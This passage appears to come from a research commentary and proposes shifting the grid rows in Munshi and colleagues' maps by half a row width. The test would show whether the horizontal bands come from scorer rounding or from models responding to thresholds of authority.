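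Munshi and colleagues used only one grid. Shifting its rows by 0.02, half their width, would help show what causes the horizontal bands in their maps. If the scorer's rounding causes them, the sparsest rows after the shift should be those starting at 0.06, 0.26, 0.46, 0.66 and 0.86. If the models are instead responding to thresholds of authority, the bands should stay where they are.
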